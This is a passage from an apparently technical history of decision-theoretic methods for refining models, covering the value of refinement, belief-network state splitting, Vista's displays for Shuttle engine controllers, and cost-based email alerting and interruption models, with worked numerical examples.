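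Let d be the amount by which the indoor value exceeds 0.61. Its probability density is 50 − 2,500d for d between 0 and 0.02. The outdoor value is lower than the indoor one with probability 50d, and then by d/2 on average. So

EVR = ∫ (50 − 2,500d) · 25d² dd, from 0 to 0.02, = 0.0008.

This is a one-in-six chance of moving the party, for an average gain of 0.005.

The paper gives 0.3008, based on an average value of 0.9208 for the best action after the refinement. That average can't be right, since neither option is ever worth more than 0.63. It should be 0.6208, so the error may be a single wrong digit. Even a perfect weather forecast would be worth only 0.248 in this model.

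**The porch.** The host is sure that a party on the porch is worth 0.81 in sun. He expects to value it at 0.17 to 0.27 in a downpour and 0.37 to 0.47 in drizzle. Its expected utility lies between

0.2 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.594

and, by the same sum, 0.634. The curve is a triangle with its peak at 0.614. He has a 24.5 percent chance of finding the porch better than the 0.62 he expects outdoors, with an average gain of 0.0047, which makes the EVR 0.0011. The printed 0.0057 comes from a range of 0.564 to 0.664, which is two and a half times too wide.

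| Refinement | Printed EVR | Correct EVR |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Utilities | 0.0273 | 0.0044 |
| Adding the porch | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |
| Splitting rain | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |

According to the printed figures, the host should start by separating downpours from drizzle. After the correction, that is the least valuable of the four refinements, and he should instead work on the probability of rain, which the paper ranks third.

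The 0.0008 leaves out one benefit of splitting rain. In the original model, an outdoor party in the rain was worth 0. Once the host sees that some rain is only drizzle, he expects an outdoor party in the rain to be worth 0.05 on average, which makes outdoors the better choice before he does any further work. If he would otherwise have held the party indoors, noticing the distinction is worth another 0.01. The formula doesn't count this because it assumes that he already acts on what he expects the refinement to show. Even with the 0.01 included, refining the probability of rain first is better.

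### What a new variable can add

Poh and Horvitz don't calculate a value for structural refinement. Suppose, for illustration, that strong and light winds are equally likely, and that the chance of rain is 0.6 in a strong wind and 0.2 in a light one. If the host can check the wind before deciding, he holds the party indoors in a strong wind, with an expected value of 0.63, and outdoors in a light one, with an expected value of 0.80. The average is 0.715, compared with 0.61 if he can't check, so adding wind to the model is worth 0.105. This is an ordinary value of information, which Poh and Horvitz treat as a special case of structural refinement.

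If he has to decide before he knows the wind, the chance of rain is still 0.4, and adding the variable helps only if it improves his estimate. For example, if thinking about the wind would lead him to revise the chance of rain to 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, his average rises from 0.61 to (0.70 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.66.

Poh and Horvitz report that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any structural refinement. In the party example, whatever probability of rain π the refined model gives, the host's best action is worth at most 0.67π + 1 · (1 − π), the expected value of choosing with knowledge of the weather. The possible values of π average 0.4, so this limit averages 0.868, which is 0.258 more than his current expected value. If the work of taking another variable into account would always reduce his expected value by more than 0.258, he can reject all such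 refinements without examining any.

The limit holds only if the utilities and the list of actions stay the same, so it doesn't apply to conceptual refinement. For example, renting a heated tent that makes the party worth 0.95 in any weather would raise his utility by 0.34.

### Choosing the next refinement

The *net* expected value of a refinement is

NEVR(R, t) = EVR(R, t) − cost of the assessment − cost of the extra computing,

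where t is the time spent on it. A larger model takes longer to solve, although Poh and Horvitz consider that cost negligible when a human analyst is advising a client. Since there are too many sequences of refinements to compare, they recommend a greedy method. It fixes an amount of effort for each refinement, carries out the one with the highest net value, recalculates and stops when no net value is positive.

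Suppose the effort of refining the probability of rain lowers the host's utility by 0.01, refining the utilities lowers it by 0.005, and either of the other refinements lowers it by 0.002. Initially, only the probability of rain is worth refining, with a net value of 0.0127. If the host settles on a probability of 0.30, the outdoor location is worth at least 0.70 and none of the other three refinements could change his decision, so he stops. If he settles on 0.39, the two locations are almost tied. Refining the utilities is then worth about 0.008, nearly twice as much as before, so he should do that next.

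Like other myopic methods, this one can miss refinements that are valuable only together, so Poh and Horvitz suggest looking further ahead when no single refinement is worthwhile.

### Splitting a state without disturbing the rest

In the party model, splitting rain affects only the decision. In a large belief network, it could also change the probabilities of variables that have nothing to do with the distinction. Kuo-Chu Chang and Robert Fung, researchers at a company called Advanced Decision Systems, worked out in 1990 how to prevent this. In *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks*, they show that it is enough to protect the variable's immediate neighborhood, meaning its direct causes, its direct effects and those effects' other causes. For any values of the causes, the sum

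Σ P(effects | state) · P(state | causes), over the variable's states,

must be the same before and after the split.

Their example is a network for identifying a military unit. The type of unit affects whether a vehicle is present, and the vehicle and the terrain affect what a sensor detects. A vehicle on good terrain produces feature A with probability 0.45. Once an analyst is fairly sure there is a vehicle, she may want to know whether it is a tank or a truck.

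If one vehicle in five is a tank whatever the unit, the new probabilities must satisfy

0.2 · P(A | tank) + 0.8 · P(A | truck) = 0.45.

For instance, she could choose 0.85 for tanks and 0.35 for trucks. The sensor then helps tell them apart, and the rest of the network is unaffected.

She has less freedom if the mix depends on the unit. In another version of the example, tanks make up 37.5 percent of the vehicles in one type of unit and 25 percent in the other. With probabilities of 0.85 for tanks and 0.35 for trucks, feature A would appear on 54 percent of the first unit's vehicles and 47.5 percent of the second's. It would therefore provide evidence about the unit that the old network didn't contain. To prevent this for any mix, she has to give tanks and trucks the same probability of producing feature A.

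Merging states raises the same difficulty. If the analyst starts with those unequal figures and merges tanks and trucks, no single probability for "vehicle" is right for both units. She can use an average of about 0.51 and accept a small error, or add an arrow from the unit to the sensor reading. The arrow keeps the probabilities exact, but as Chang and Fung observe, it complicates a network that merging was meant to simplify.

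Their rules specify how to split or merge states consistently. They don't determine whether doing so is worth the effort.

### Changing the level of detail as a machine runs

Poh, Horvitz and Michael Fehling of Stanford combined both questions in *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models*, which first appeared in 1994. Their system controls an automated milling machine, which cuts metal. It has to judge the state of the machine from sensors that measure sound, cutting force and electric current, then decide whether to adjust anything. It stores the possible states in a hierarchy:

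| Broad state | More specific | Most specific |
|---|---|---|
| Within normal limits | – | – |
| Outside normal limits | Tool failure | Chatter (vertical or horizontal), wear, breakage |
| | Sensor failure | Sound sensor, force sensor, current sensor |
| | Transient state | Tool entering or leaving the metal |

Each link in the hierarchy has a probability. If tool failure has a probability of 0.10 and wear 0.05, wear accounts for half of tool failures. The system also stores how likely each sensor reading is in each state. It can calculate this probability for a broad state as a weighted average over the specific ones, like the utility of a group in TUBA. When a reading is equally likely in every member of a group, the system stores its probability once, for the group. For example, the motor draws the same current whether the tool is entering or leaving the metal.

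A *conceptual cover* is a set of concepts from the hierarchy, possibly from different levels, of which exactly one must be true. "Within limits" and "outside limits" form a cover, as do "within limits", "tool failure", "sensor failure" and "transient state". The milling hierarchy has 14 covers, counting the trivial one that makes no distinctions. A hierarchy that divides every concept in two, five times over, has 458,330 covers.

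The system therefore changes its cover step by step. It can *specialize* a concept by replacing it with its immediate subdivisions, or *generalize* several concepts by replacing them with the concept above them. The net value of a step is the increase in the expected value of the recommended action, minus the cost of building the new model and the extra cost of solving it. The system chooses each step by the same greedy method.

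To see where a gain might come from, suppose the machine knows that it has a tool failure, and the sound has just risen sharply:

| | Chatter | Wear | Breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual share of tool failures | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Share given the rise in sound | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Utility of a shallower cut | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Utility of a new tool | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In a coarse model that treats tool failure as one state and uses the usual shares, a new tool is worth 0.69 and a shallower cut 0.61, so the new tool is the better choice. In a model that separates the three failures, the sound can help distinguish them, and the shallower cut is worth 0.78 and the new tool 0.57. Specializing "tool failure" is therefore worth about 0.215. If building and solving the larger model reduces that value by 0.06, the net value is 0.155.

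The machine may also have an uncertain deadline, such as the moment when a damaged tool will ruin the part. If the deadline comes first, it has to act on its current model. The net value is then

P(in time) · (gain − cost of the time used) − P(too late) · cost of the time until the deadline.

With a loss of 0.06 whether or not the machine finishes, and an 80 percent chance that it does, this is 0.8 × 0.155 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.112. With a 20 percent chance it is −0.017, so the machine should act at once.

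These figures assume that the gain is known beforehand. Calculating it exactly means solving the detailed model, which is the work the system is meant to avoid. Poh and colleagues say it can be estimated for some kinds of model, such as those in which sensor readings are independent once the state is known.

They describe how the system might guide a machine they call T1000. The machine starts with new tools and recently checked sensors, so failures are unlikely. The system distinguishes only between being inside and outside normal limits, and does nothing. Then the sound gets louder and the cutting force starts to vary. The system switches to a cover that separates chatter, wear and breakage, and reduces the depth of the cut to 0.5 millimeters. When the readings change, it returns to the original two states. An hour later the tool has been used a good deal, so the system moves to an intermediate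 cover with "tool failure" as a single state, and halves the speed at which the tool advances.

Going from two states to six takes two specializing steps, so a strictly greedy system would do it only if the first step looked worthwhile by itself. In *Probabilistic Conceptual Network*, a companion paper from 1993, Poh and Fehling mention other reasons to change the level of detail. A hard steel known to break tools justifies closer monitoring, while the loss of important sensors may leave only the two broadest states.

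The scenario only illustrates the method. It gives no probabilities, utilities or running times, and doesn't compare the method with a machine that always uses the same model. Poh and colleagues plausibly argue that a machine with a fixed model would respond too slowly in an emergency, but a well-chosen fixed coarse model might do almost as well as their method without calculating which cover to use.

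### Valuing ideas that nobody has had yet

The approach depends on probabilities for what further thought will reveal. The host has to guess how far his estimate of the chance of rain might shift, and the calculated value of refining it depends on that guess. If he expected more thought to leave the probability between 0.395 and 0.405, the average would still be 0.4, but every value in that range would favor staying indoors, so the refinement would be worth 0.

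The value of considering a new action is harder to calculate. The host has to describe how good a porch party might be, and to do that he must already have considered it. He can use the formula to value assessing the porch in detail, but he can't use it in the same way to value another ten minutes of looking for options that haven't occurred to him.

Poh and Horvitz replied that experienced analysts already have a sense of how much different kinds of work tend to improve a model. They suspected that one could obtain fairly stable probabilities for typical situations, and proposed that automated systems collect statistics on how refinements turn out. Such statistics can also cover options nobody has thought of yet. Suppose an analyst's records show that in 20 of 100 similar cases, an extra hour spent looking for options found a better one, with an average gain of 0.05. The expected gain from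 another hour is then about 0.01, even though she can't say what she will find. But Poh and Horvitz had not yet collected such data, and these records are of little use for a decision unlike any before.

Economists and philosophers have since studied the same difficulty under the name of *growing awareness*. Much of their work asks what a person should believe after a new possibility occurs to her. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism* in 2013. This rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same:

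P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F),

where P₀ is her probability before the discovery and P₁ is her probability after it. If the host had considered only sun at 0.6 and rain at 0.4, and now gives hail a probability of 0.1, sun falls to 0.54 and rain to 0.36. The rule doesn't determine the 0.1. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds that a discovery often brings ordinary evidence with it. A host who first thinks of hail because he hears it on the roof also learns that it is hailing, so his probabilities may change for both reasons.

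Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that no general rule of this kind can be right. In one example, a person wonders whether her partner and her friend are having an affair or are just good friends. Then she realizes that they may be meeting to plan a surprise party. This should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from similar cases that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for the probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about her original probabilities may reasonably abandon them when she becomes aware of something new.

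An analyst deciding whether to keep thinking faces the separate problem of anticipating what she might discover. Steele and Stefánsson propose adding a catch-all state to the decision model for whatever she suspects she has missed. They apply this to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might give the outcomes she can list a total probability of 0.9 and expect the project to be 10 units better than doing nothing if one of them occurs. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and expects the project to be 100 units worse than doing nothing in that state, the total is 9 − 10 = −1, and she should decide against it. They suggest that she base her estimate for the catch-all on how badly the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out. Poh and Horvitz similarly appeal to past experience.

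They also defend a principle called *Awareness Reflection*. If a person expects only to become more aware, her present probability for any event should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later:

P(E) = Σ P(i) · Pᵢ(E),

where the sum runs over the sets of beliefs she might end up with, P(i) is the chance that she ends up with set i, and Pᵢ(E) is the probability of E in that set. Anyone who breaks this rule will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The party example follows the same rule when it uses 0.4, the average of the probabilities the host might reach, for his immediate decision. But the rule fixes only the average. The value of refinement also depends on how widely the later probabilities may vary, and no principle of consistency can supply that.

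Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, formally model a person who expects surprises. They imagine two drugs, each of which may succeed, fail or have an effect nobody can yet describe. This makes nine possible states, of which only four are fully described. Their theory uses the person's choices to derive a probability and a utility for the unknown effects, with a low utility representing fear and a high one excitement. They leave the discovery of new actions for later work. Discovering a third drug, for example, would divide each of the nine states into three, because it too could succeed, fail or have an unknown effect.

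Becoming aware of a possibility also affects what information is worth. Quiggin (2013) compares the two in *The value of information and the value of awareness*. Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and a farmer who has never thought of wet years plants only for dry ones. She earns 2 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one, for an average of 1. If the best mixed planting earns 1.5 in either kind of year, becoming aware of wet years is worth 0.5, and a perfect forecast is then worth another 0.5. If the mixed planting earns only 1, awareness is worth nothing and the forecast is worth 1. The total is the same in both cases. However, only someone who already knows about wet years can do this calculation, so the farmer can't use it to decide in advance how much effort to spend looking for what she has missed. Galanis shows in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can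 even harm someone with such gaps, because she may misinterpret it.

Computer scientists have taken a more practical approach by making discovery an action in the model. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), an agent that doesn't know all of its possible actions can choose to explore, which may reveal a new one. If exploring is likely enough to succeed, the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible in a reasonable time. This approach requires a probability of discovery, as Poh and Horvitz's method does, but no description of what the agent will discover.

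In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), an agent learns from an expert about missing parts of its decision problem and adds them while changing its existing model as little as possible. The agent can infer that it has never taken a newly discovered action, but the past values of a newly discovered uncertain variable remain hidden. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the approach to agents that make a series of decisions, and explores ways for them to keep what they learned before each discovery.

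## 1995 to 2005: what to show people and when to interrupt them

The milling system changed how much detail a machine reasoned about. Horvitz also studied how much detail a computer should show a person who has to act quickly. His main example was Vista, a project begun in 1991 to help flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. He worked on it with Matthew Barry, a propulsion specialist at Mission Control, and with colleagues at Rockwell. At Microsoft he later applied similar reasoning to email alerts and other notifications, which can interrupt people.

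### Watching the Shuttle's engines

The Shuttle had two large engines for changing its orbit and three banks of small thrusters for finer movements. During a burn, when a large engine was firing, controllers watched its pressures, temperatures and valve positions. If something looked wrong, they could continue the burn, stop it or switch to one of two backup arrangements. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force it down in the ocean or make it miss a chance to return to Earth.

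The old main screen showed readings for both engines and all the thrusters at once. Controllers had to call up further screens of number tables to see how fuel levels were changing. These displays were hard to read in a crisis, especially for trainees.

A reading can also be wrong because its sensor has failed. Vista's belief networks therefore represent the state of the engine and the state of each sensor separately:

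helium pressure → gauge reading ← gauge failure

Suppose the pressure is low in 1 percent of burns and each of two gauges has a 4 percent chance of having failed. A working gauge is always right, and a failed one reads low half the time. One low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.01 to 0.33. If the other gauge also reads low, the probability rises to 0.96, but if it reads normal, the probability falls back to 0.01. The networks also represent how sensors fail. For example, a rising reading from a tank that can only be emptying is a sign of a broken sensor.

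Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online* that experienced controllers can usually identify a fault easily when all the sensors work. This is much harder when an earlier failure has disabled many of the main sensors. The network can then combine the remaining evidence.

Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe the first prototype in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. Each engine or bank of thrusters has its own panel. When the probability that an engine is healthy falls below a threshold, its panel expands to show more detail. The program also lists the possible faults in two orders, by probability and by probability multiplied by the harm done by each second of delay. In the second list, a fault with a probability of 0.1 that does 20 units of harm per second ranks above one with a probability of 0.6 that does 1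 unit.

Vista-II, which ran on Mission Control's own workstations, went into service in 1993. It also ranked the four possible responses by expected utility.

### What a hidden reading is worth

These displays expanded according to fixed thresholds. In a paper presented two years later, Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, proposed choosing what to show by its effect on the controller's decision. They called their measure the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI). It compares two actions using a *gold-standard model*, the best available decision model with all the evidence the computer holds:

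EVRI(e) = EU(A₁ | all evidence) − EU(A₀ | all evidence).

Here A₀ is the action the controller would choose from what is already on the screen, and A₁ is the one she would choose after also seeing e. The value of an ordinary observation is an average over its possible results, but the computer already has this reading, so EVRI involves no such average. If the reading wouldn't change her action, its EVRI is 0.

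Suppose she has to continue a burn or stop it:

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.7 |

She should stop if the probability of a fault is above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 0.33. At first she puts it at 0.10. Gauge A gives an alarming reading, which by itself would raise the probability to 0.70. Gauge B reads normal, and the two readings together put the probability at 0.05. The computer has both readings, so it uses 0.05 to evaluate every possible display:

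| Gauges shown | Probability she infers | Her action | Expected utility, given both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | Continue | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.70 | Stop | 0.695 |
| B only | Below 0.01 | Continue | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.05 | Continue | 0.95 |

The figure for B alone assumes that the gauges' errors are independent. Showing only gauge A has an EVRI of −0.255, because it changes her decision from right to wrong. Showing both gauges has an EVRI of 0, since she would have continued the burn anyway.

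This is consistent with the rule that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. The rule concerns the average over all possible results of an observation, calculated before anyone sees the result. Suppose gauge A gives its alarming reading in 63 percent of burns with the fault and 3 percent of burns without it. A controller who sees gauge A whatever it reads will sometimes stop a healthy engine, but her expected utility is 0.93, compared with 0.90 if she never sees it.

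In the example, the computer already has evidence that this is probably one of those times. If it shows only gauge A, the controller treats the selected evidence as if it were all the evidence. She could partly protect herself if she knew how the program chose what to show, because the absence of gauge B would then be evidence too.

### Time to read

Showing more also takes up the controller's time. The *net* expected value of revealed information includes this delay:

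NEVRI(e) = EU(A₁ at time t₁ | all evidence) − EU(A₀ at time t₀ | all evidence),

where t₀ is the time she needs to read the original display and t₁ the time she needs to read the fuller one.

Suppose that in another burn she would put the probability of a fault at 0.2 from the main display and continue, but all the evidence together puts it at 0.8. Adding one pressure reading would raise her estimate to 0.5 and take her three seconds to review. Adding that reading and a set of trend graphs would raise it to 0.8 and take 15 seconds. She would stop the burn in either case, so both displays would be worth 0.42 if reviewing them took no time. If each second of delay lowers the utility of stopping a faulty engine by 0.02, the pressure reading alone is worth 0.37 and the fuller display only 0.18. The program should leave out the graphs, even though they would make her estimate more accurate.

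As with sets of medical tests, there are usually too many possible displays to compare them all. Horvitz and Barry therefore suggest comparing a few prepared groups of readings, or considering only the next one or two readings to add. They also describe a version that needs no estimate of reading time. It searches for the smallest set of readings that would lead the controller to the action the gold-standard model recommends, and lets her ask for more.

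### Predicting what a trainee will do

EVRI assumes that the controller draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees. A trainee may not, so Horvitz and Barry also define the *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI), which uses a probability for each action the person might take:

EVDI(e) = Σ P(A | E, e) · EU(A at t₁ | all evidence) − Σ P(A | E) · EU(A at t₀ | all evidence).

E is what the screen already shows, and the sums run over the actions. A model of the user gives the probability of each action, but the gold-standard model still determines how good each action is.

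Suppose a trainee is handling the burn with the conflicting gauges from the earlier example, and that reading time doesn't matter. If she sees neither gauge, she has a 90 percent chance of continuing, for an expected utility of 0.9245. If she sees both, the alarming one worries her and her chance of continuing falls to 50 percent, which lowers her expected utility to 0.8225. Showing both readings therefore has an EVDI of −0.102 for her, compared with zero for an expert. If a graph made it obvious that gauge A was broken and raised her chance of continuing to 95 percent, showing it with both readings would have an EVDI of about 0.013.

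To model trainees' beliefs, Horvitz and Barry asked the trainers to simplify the expert's belief network. The trainers removed distinctions that a trainee wouldn't make and changed some of the probabilities. To predict trainees' actions, Horvitz and Barry assumed either that trainees always choose the action that looks best to them or that they are only more likely to choose actions that look better. They thought that studies of real users would be needed to check and adjust these models. They preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and saw more promise for EVDI in training.

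### Evidence that Vista helped

Unlike most of the methods in Horvitz's earlier papers, Vista was used in real missions. Barry and colleagues surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for these burns to obtain the model's probabilities and utilities. They report that these figures worked extremely well in rigorous tests. According to Horvitz and Barry, experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the displays and recommendations.

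This is good evidence that the program was usable and that controllers liked it. It doesn't show that they made faster or better decisions, because neither paper compares controllers working with and without Vista. The same controllers could have handled some simulated faults with the old screen and others with Vista.

The use of Vista-II also provides little evidence about EVRI, because Horvitz and Barry had used EVRI only in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, to highlight important readings in color. Vista-II replaced a summary with a detailed list of faults whenever the probability of any fault passed a threshold that the controller could adjust. In 1995 Horvitz and Barry expected Vista-III to be certified for flight within a year.

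### When the model is wrong

A program that hides data relies on its model to determine which data matter. Suppose an engine develops a fault that the belief network doesn't include. The readings that would reveal the fault to an experienced controller may not change the action the model recommends, in which case their EVRI is 0 and the program leaves them out.

Vista's designers tried to limit this danger. The panels for the engines and thrusters keep their relative positions when they grow or shrink, so controllers know where to look. Controllers can open any panel in more detail from a small menu, which in the first prototype was laid out like the main screen. They can also override the program's choices.

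Horvitz and Barry also suggest highlighting important readings instead of removing the others. For each reading, the program calculates how much worse the controller's decision would be if that reading alone were hidden. In the example with two gauges, hiding gauge A would make no difference, but hiding gauge B would lead her to stop the burn and lose 0.255. The program would highlight gauge B, whose reading corrects the false alarm.

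Highlighting leaves all the data on the screen, but a wrong model can still draw attention to the wrong place. The calculation can also miss important gauges because it considers hiding only one at a time. If two gauges both indicate a real fault and either would be enough to make her stop, hiding one doesn't change her decision, so neither is highlighted.

Vista-II also lets controllers set it to stop updating its probabilities once one of them passes a chosen level, because some faults produce a clear pattern at first and later look like something else. This preserves a correct early diagnosis, but it would also keep the program from correcting a mistaken one.

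### Is a message worth an interruption?

A flight controller is already looking at the screen, but an alert may reach someone who is busy with other work. Its value must therefore outweigh the interruption as well as the time it takes to read. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), on software for supervising teams as they carry out a plan, accordingly distinguishes the value of information from the value of an alert. It warns that people under stress will quickly discard an aid that alerts them every second.

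In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, presented in 1999, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel calculate the balance for email. A belief network estimates what the user is doing from her calendar, her typing and mouse movements, and the sounds in her office. The *expected cost of alerting* is

ECA = Σ P(F) · C(A, F), summed over the states of attention F,

where C(A, F) is the cost of alert A when she is in state F. Suppose the probabilities and costs are:

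| | Writing | Browsing | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a large notice with a chime | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Cost of a small silent notice | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0 |

The large notice has an expected cost of $1.35 and the small one $0.33.

Now a message arrives, and an email classifier gives it a 30 percent chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay costs $0.20 if the message is urgent and $0.01 if it isn't. The message's *expected criticality* is the average cost per minute, 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01, or $0.067.

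Without an alert, the user will eventually check her email anyway. If she is equally likely to do so in ten minutes or in 40, an immediate alert saves 25 minutes on average and is worth 25 × $0.067, or about $1.68. The *net expected value of the alert* is

NEVA = value of reading the message sooner − ECA,

which is about $0.33 for the large notice, so sending it is better than sending no alert. If she were sure to check her email in ten minutes, reading the message sooner would be worth only $0.67. The large notice would then cost more than it is worth, but the small one would still be worthwhile.

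Several messages can share one interruption. If a large notice costs $1.60, it is not worthwhile for a single message worth $0.67, but it is for three such messages, which are worth $2.01 together. Horvitz and colleagues note that adding the values may overstate the benefit when the messages are about the same thing.

A constant cost per minute is also a simplification. For example, news about a meeting loses value quickly as the meeting approaches and much more slowly afterward.

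### Priorities and the Notification Platform

The Priorities system, which Microsoft employees began using in 1998, put these ideas into practice. It sorted their email by urgency and could forward urgent messages to a phone or pager. Microsoft later sold a version as Outlook Mobile Manager.

Priorities learned from examples to recognize urgent messages. It based its ratings on who sent a message, whether the user was the only recipient, and whether the message contained future dates or phrases such as "as soon as possible". Horvitz and colleagues trained one version on about 1,500 messages. One of them then rated the urgency of 200 messages received over three days, and his ratings correlated at 0.9 with the program's. That is a strong result, but it comes from one person's mail, and the rater had helped design the system.

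Early versions of Priorities forwarded an urgent message only after the user had been away for a set time. Later versions learned the user's habits and could forward the message at once if, for example, she had at least an 85 percent chance of being away for 30 minutes.

A later system, the Notification Platform, also chose among devices and kinds of alert. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues described it in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003). To estimate which of about 15 states of attention the user was in, it combined evidence from her calendar, her software, a microphone and a camera that tracked her head.

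The platform's calculation includes how likely she is to notice each kind of alert, how much of the message it conveys and how disruptive it is. Suppose that in the example above she would see the large notice 95 percent of the time and the small one 60 percent of the time. The large notice is then worth 0.95 × $1.68 − $1.35, or about $0.25, and the small one 0.60 × $1.68 − $0.33, or about $0.68. The small silent notice is better, even though she would miss it 40 percent of the time.

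Users supply the cost figures by saying how much they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each state. Horvitz and Apacible report in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* that people were comfortable doing this, but the amounts may still be unstable or inaccurate, and the recommendations can depend heavily on them. If the small notice cost three times as much in every state, it would be worse than no alert only when its cost exceeded $1.01, but the large notice would already be better at $0.99.

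### Learning when people are busy

The early models of attention were built by hand. From 2002 Horvitz and his colleagues trained models on records of real people, starting with Coordinate, a system that predicts where someone will be and whether they can be interrupted. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues trained it on the first 559 appointments in one person's calendar and tested it on the last 100. It was right 92 percent of the time about whether he attended a meeting, and 81 percent of the time about whether his interruptibility during a meeting was low, medium or high. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for about 64 percent and 50 percent of all 659 appointments, respectively.

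*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, credits Horvitz and his colleagues with the first tool for predicting the cost of interruptions by phone calls. It also describes a later study that found this cost varied widely among users and therefore recommended personalized models.

Horvitz and Apacible had already found large differences between people. They filmed two people at work for five hours each and had them label every moment of the video as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They divided the recordings into two-second segments, trained a model on 85 percent of them and tested it on the rest:

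| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Model using software activity and calendar | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Model that also uses camera and microphone | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Other person's model | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Model trained on three people | 0.55 | 0.66 |

When tested on the other person, each person's model did worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on both of them and a third person did much better. The camera and microphone added little to the information from the computer itself, which is useful because most people would rather not be filmed.

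The models would probably be less accurate on a new day than in this test. Horvitz and Apacible chose the test segments at random, and the first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 segments. Most test segments therefore came within seconds of training segments with the same label and much the same activity. Coordinate's test was more realistic in this respect because it used later appointments.

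Labeling hours of video is also a lot of work. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible present a program that occasionally asks the user whether she is busy and learns to predict this from the answers. After several weeks, its accuracy for four people was 87, 70, 85 and 71 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each person was busy, since a program that always predicts "busy" is 85 percent accurate for someone who is busy 85 percent of the time. The questions were themselves interruptions, and the participants found them somewhat annoying.

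### Waiting for a free moment

The 1999 formula compares alerting the user now with not alerting her at all. A program can also hold the alert until she is free or a time limit passes, whichever comes first. Horvitz and his colleagues called this *bounded deferral*.

Whether delaying messages until people are free works depends on how long they stay busy. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined 4,803 busy periods of 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The periods averaged 43 seconds, and most ended within two minutes. They also replayed a week of email for two people. With no delay, 20 messages would have interrupted one of them while busy and 80 the other. A delay of up to four minutes would have cut these numbers to four and zero.

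These were calculations from records, so nobody experienced the delayed alerts. The employees had also defined "busy" by simple rules based on which program they were using and whether anyone was talking nearby. Someone who switches from a report to a web page for ten seconds may count as free under these rules while still thinking about the report.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, derive the best time limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from delaying the message by time t, and g(t) the chance that she is still busy after that time. The expected cost of a limit t is

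W(t) = [c + f(t)] · g(t) + ∫ f(s) · [−g′(s)] ds, from 0 to t.

The first term covers the case in which she is still busy at the limit. The integral covers the cases in which she becomes free earlier, so that the only loss comes from the delay. If busy periods end at a constant rate λ, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

f′(t) < λ · c.

In words, the message must be losing value more slowly than the expected saving from her becoming free.

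Suppose interrupting her costs $2 and busy periods last 43 seconds on average. Then λ · c is about $2.79 per minute. The email in the earlier example loses only $0.067 per minute, so the program should hold it until she is free. Waiting costs about $0.05 on average, compared with $2 for interrupting her now.

A limit on waiting becomes useful when the loss from delay starts to grow faster. Suppose a message says that a meeting will start in five minutes. Delaying the message costs almost nothing for the first three minutes and $4 per minute for the last two. The program should wait up to three minutes for her to be free, then interrupt her if she is still busy, which would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time.

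Real busy periods don't end at a constant rate. A person who has already been busy for ten minutes may well be busy for another ten, so Achloptas and Horvitz planned to update the estimate as time passes.

### Do better-timed alerts help?

Predicting busy periods accurately is useful only if people benefit from the resulting alerts. In *Notifications and Awareness* (2009), Shamsi Iqbal and Horvitz recorded office workers' use of software for two weeks and studied what happened when the workers had no email alerts. Some concentrated better, but others interrupted themselves more often to check for new mail. This complicates the 1999 calculation, which depends on how soon the user will look at her email without an alert, because turning alerts off can change how soon she looks.

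Controlled studies have shown that notifications disrupt people less when they are timed to fit the structure of the task. But researchers scheduled those notifications by hand, so the results don't show how well a program would find the right moments.

A program could also deliver messages in batches at fixed times, which requires no model of the user's attention. So a fair test of a system that uses such a model would compare it with fixed-time batches as well as with immediate alerts.

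### Alerting people to surprises

An alert is also wasted if it tells people what they already expect. JamBayes, a traffic service for the Seattle area, was Horvitz's most direct attempt to avoid this. Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues described it in *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise*, presented in 2005. At that time, more than 2,500 Microsoft employees were using the service on phones and computers.

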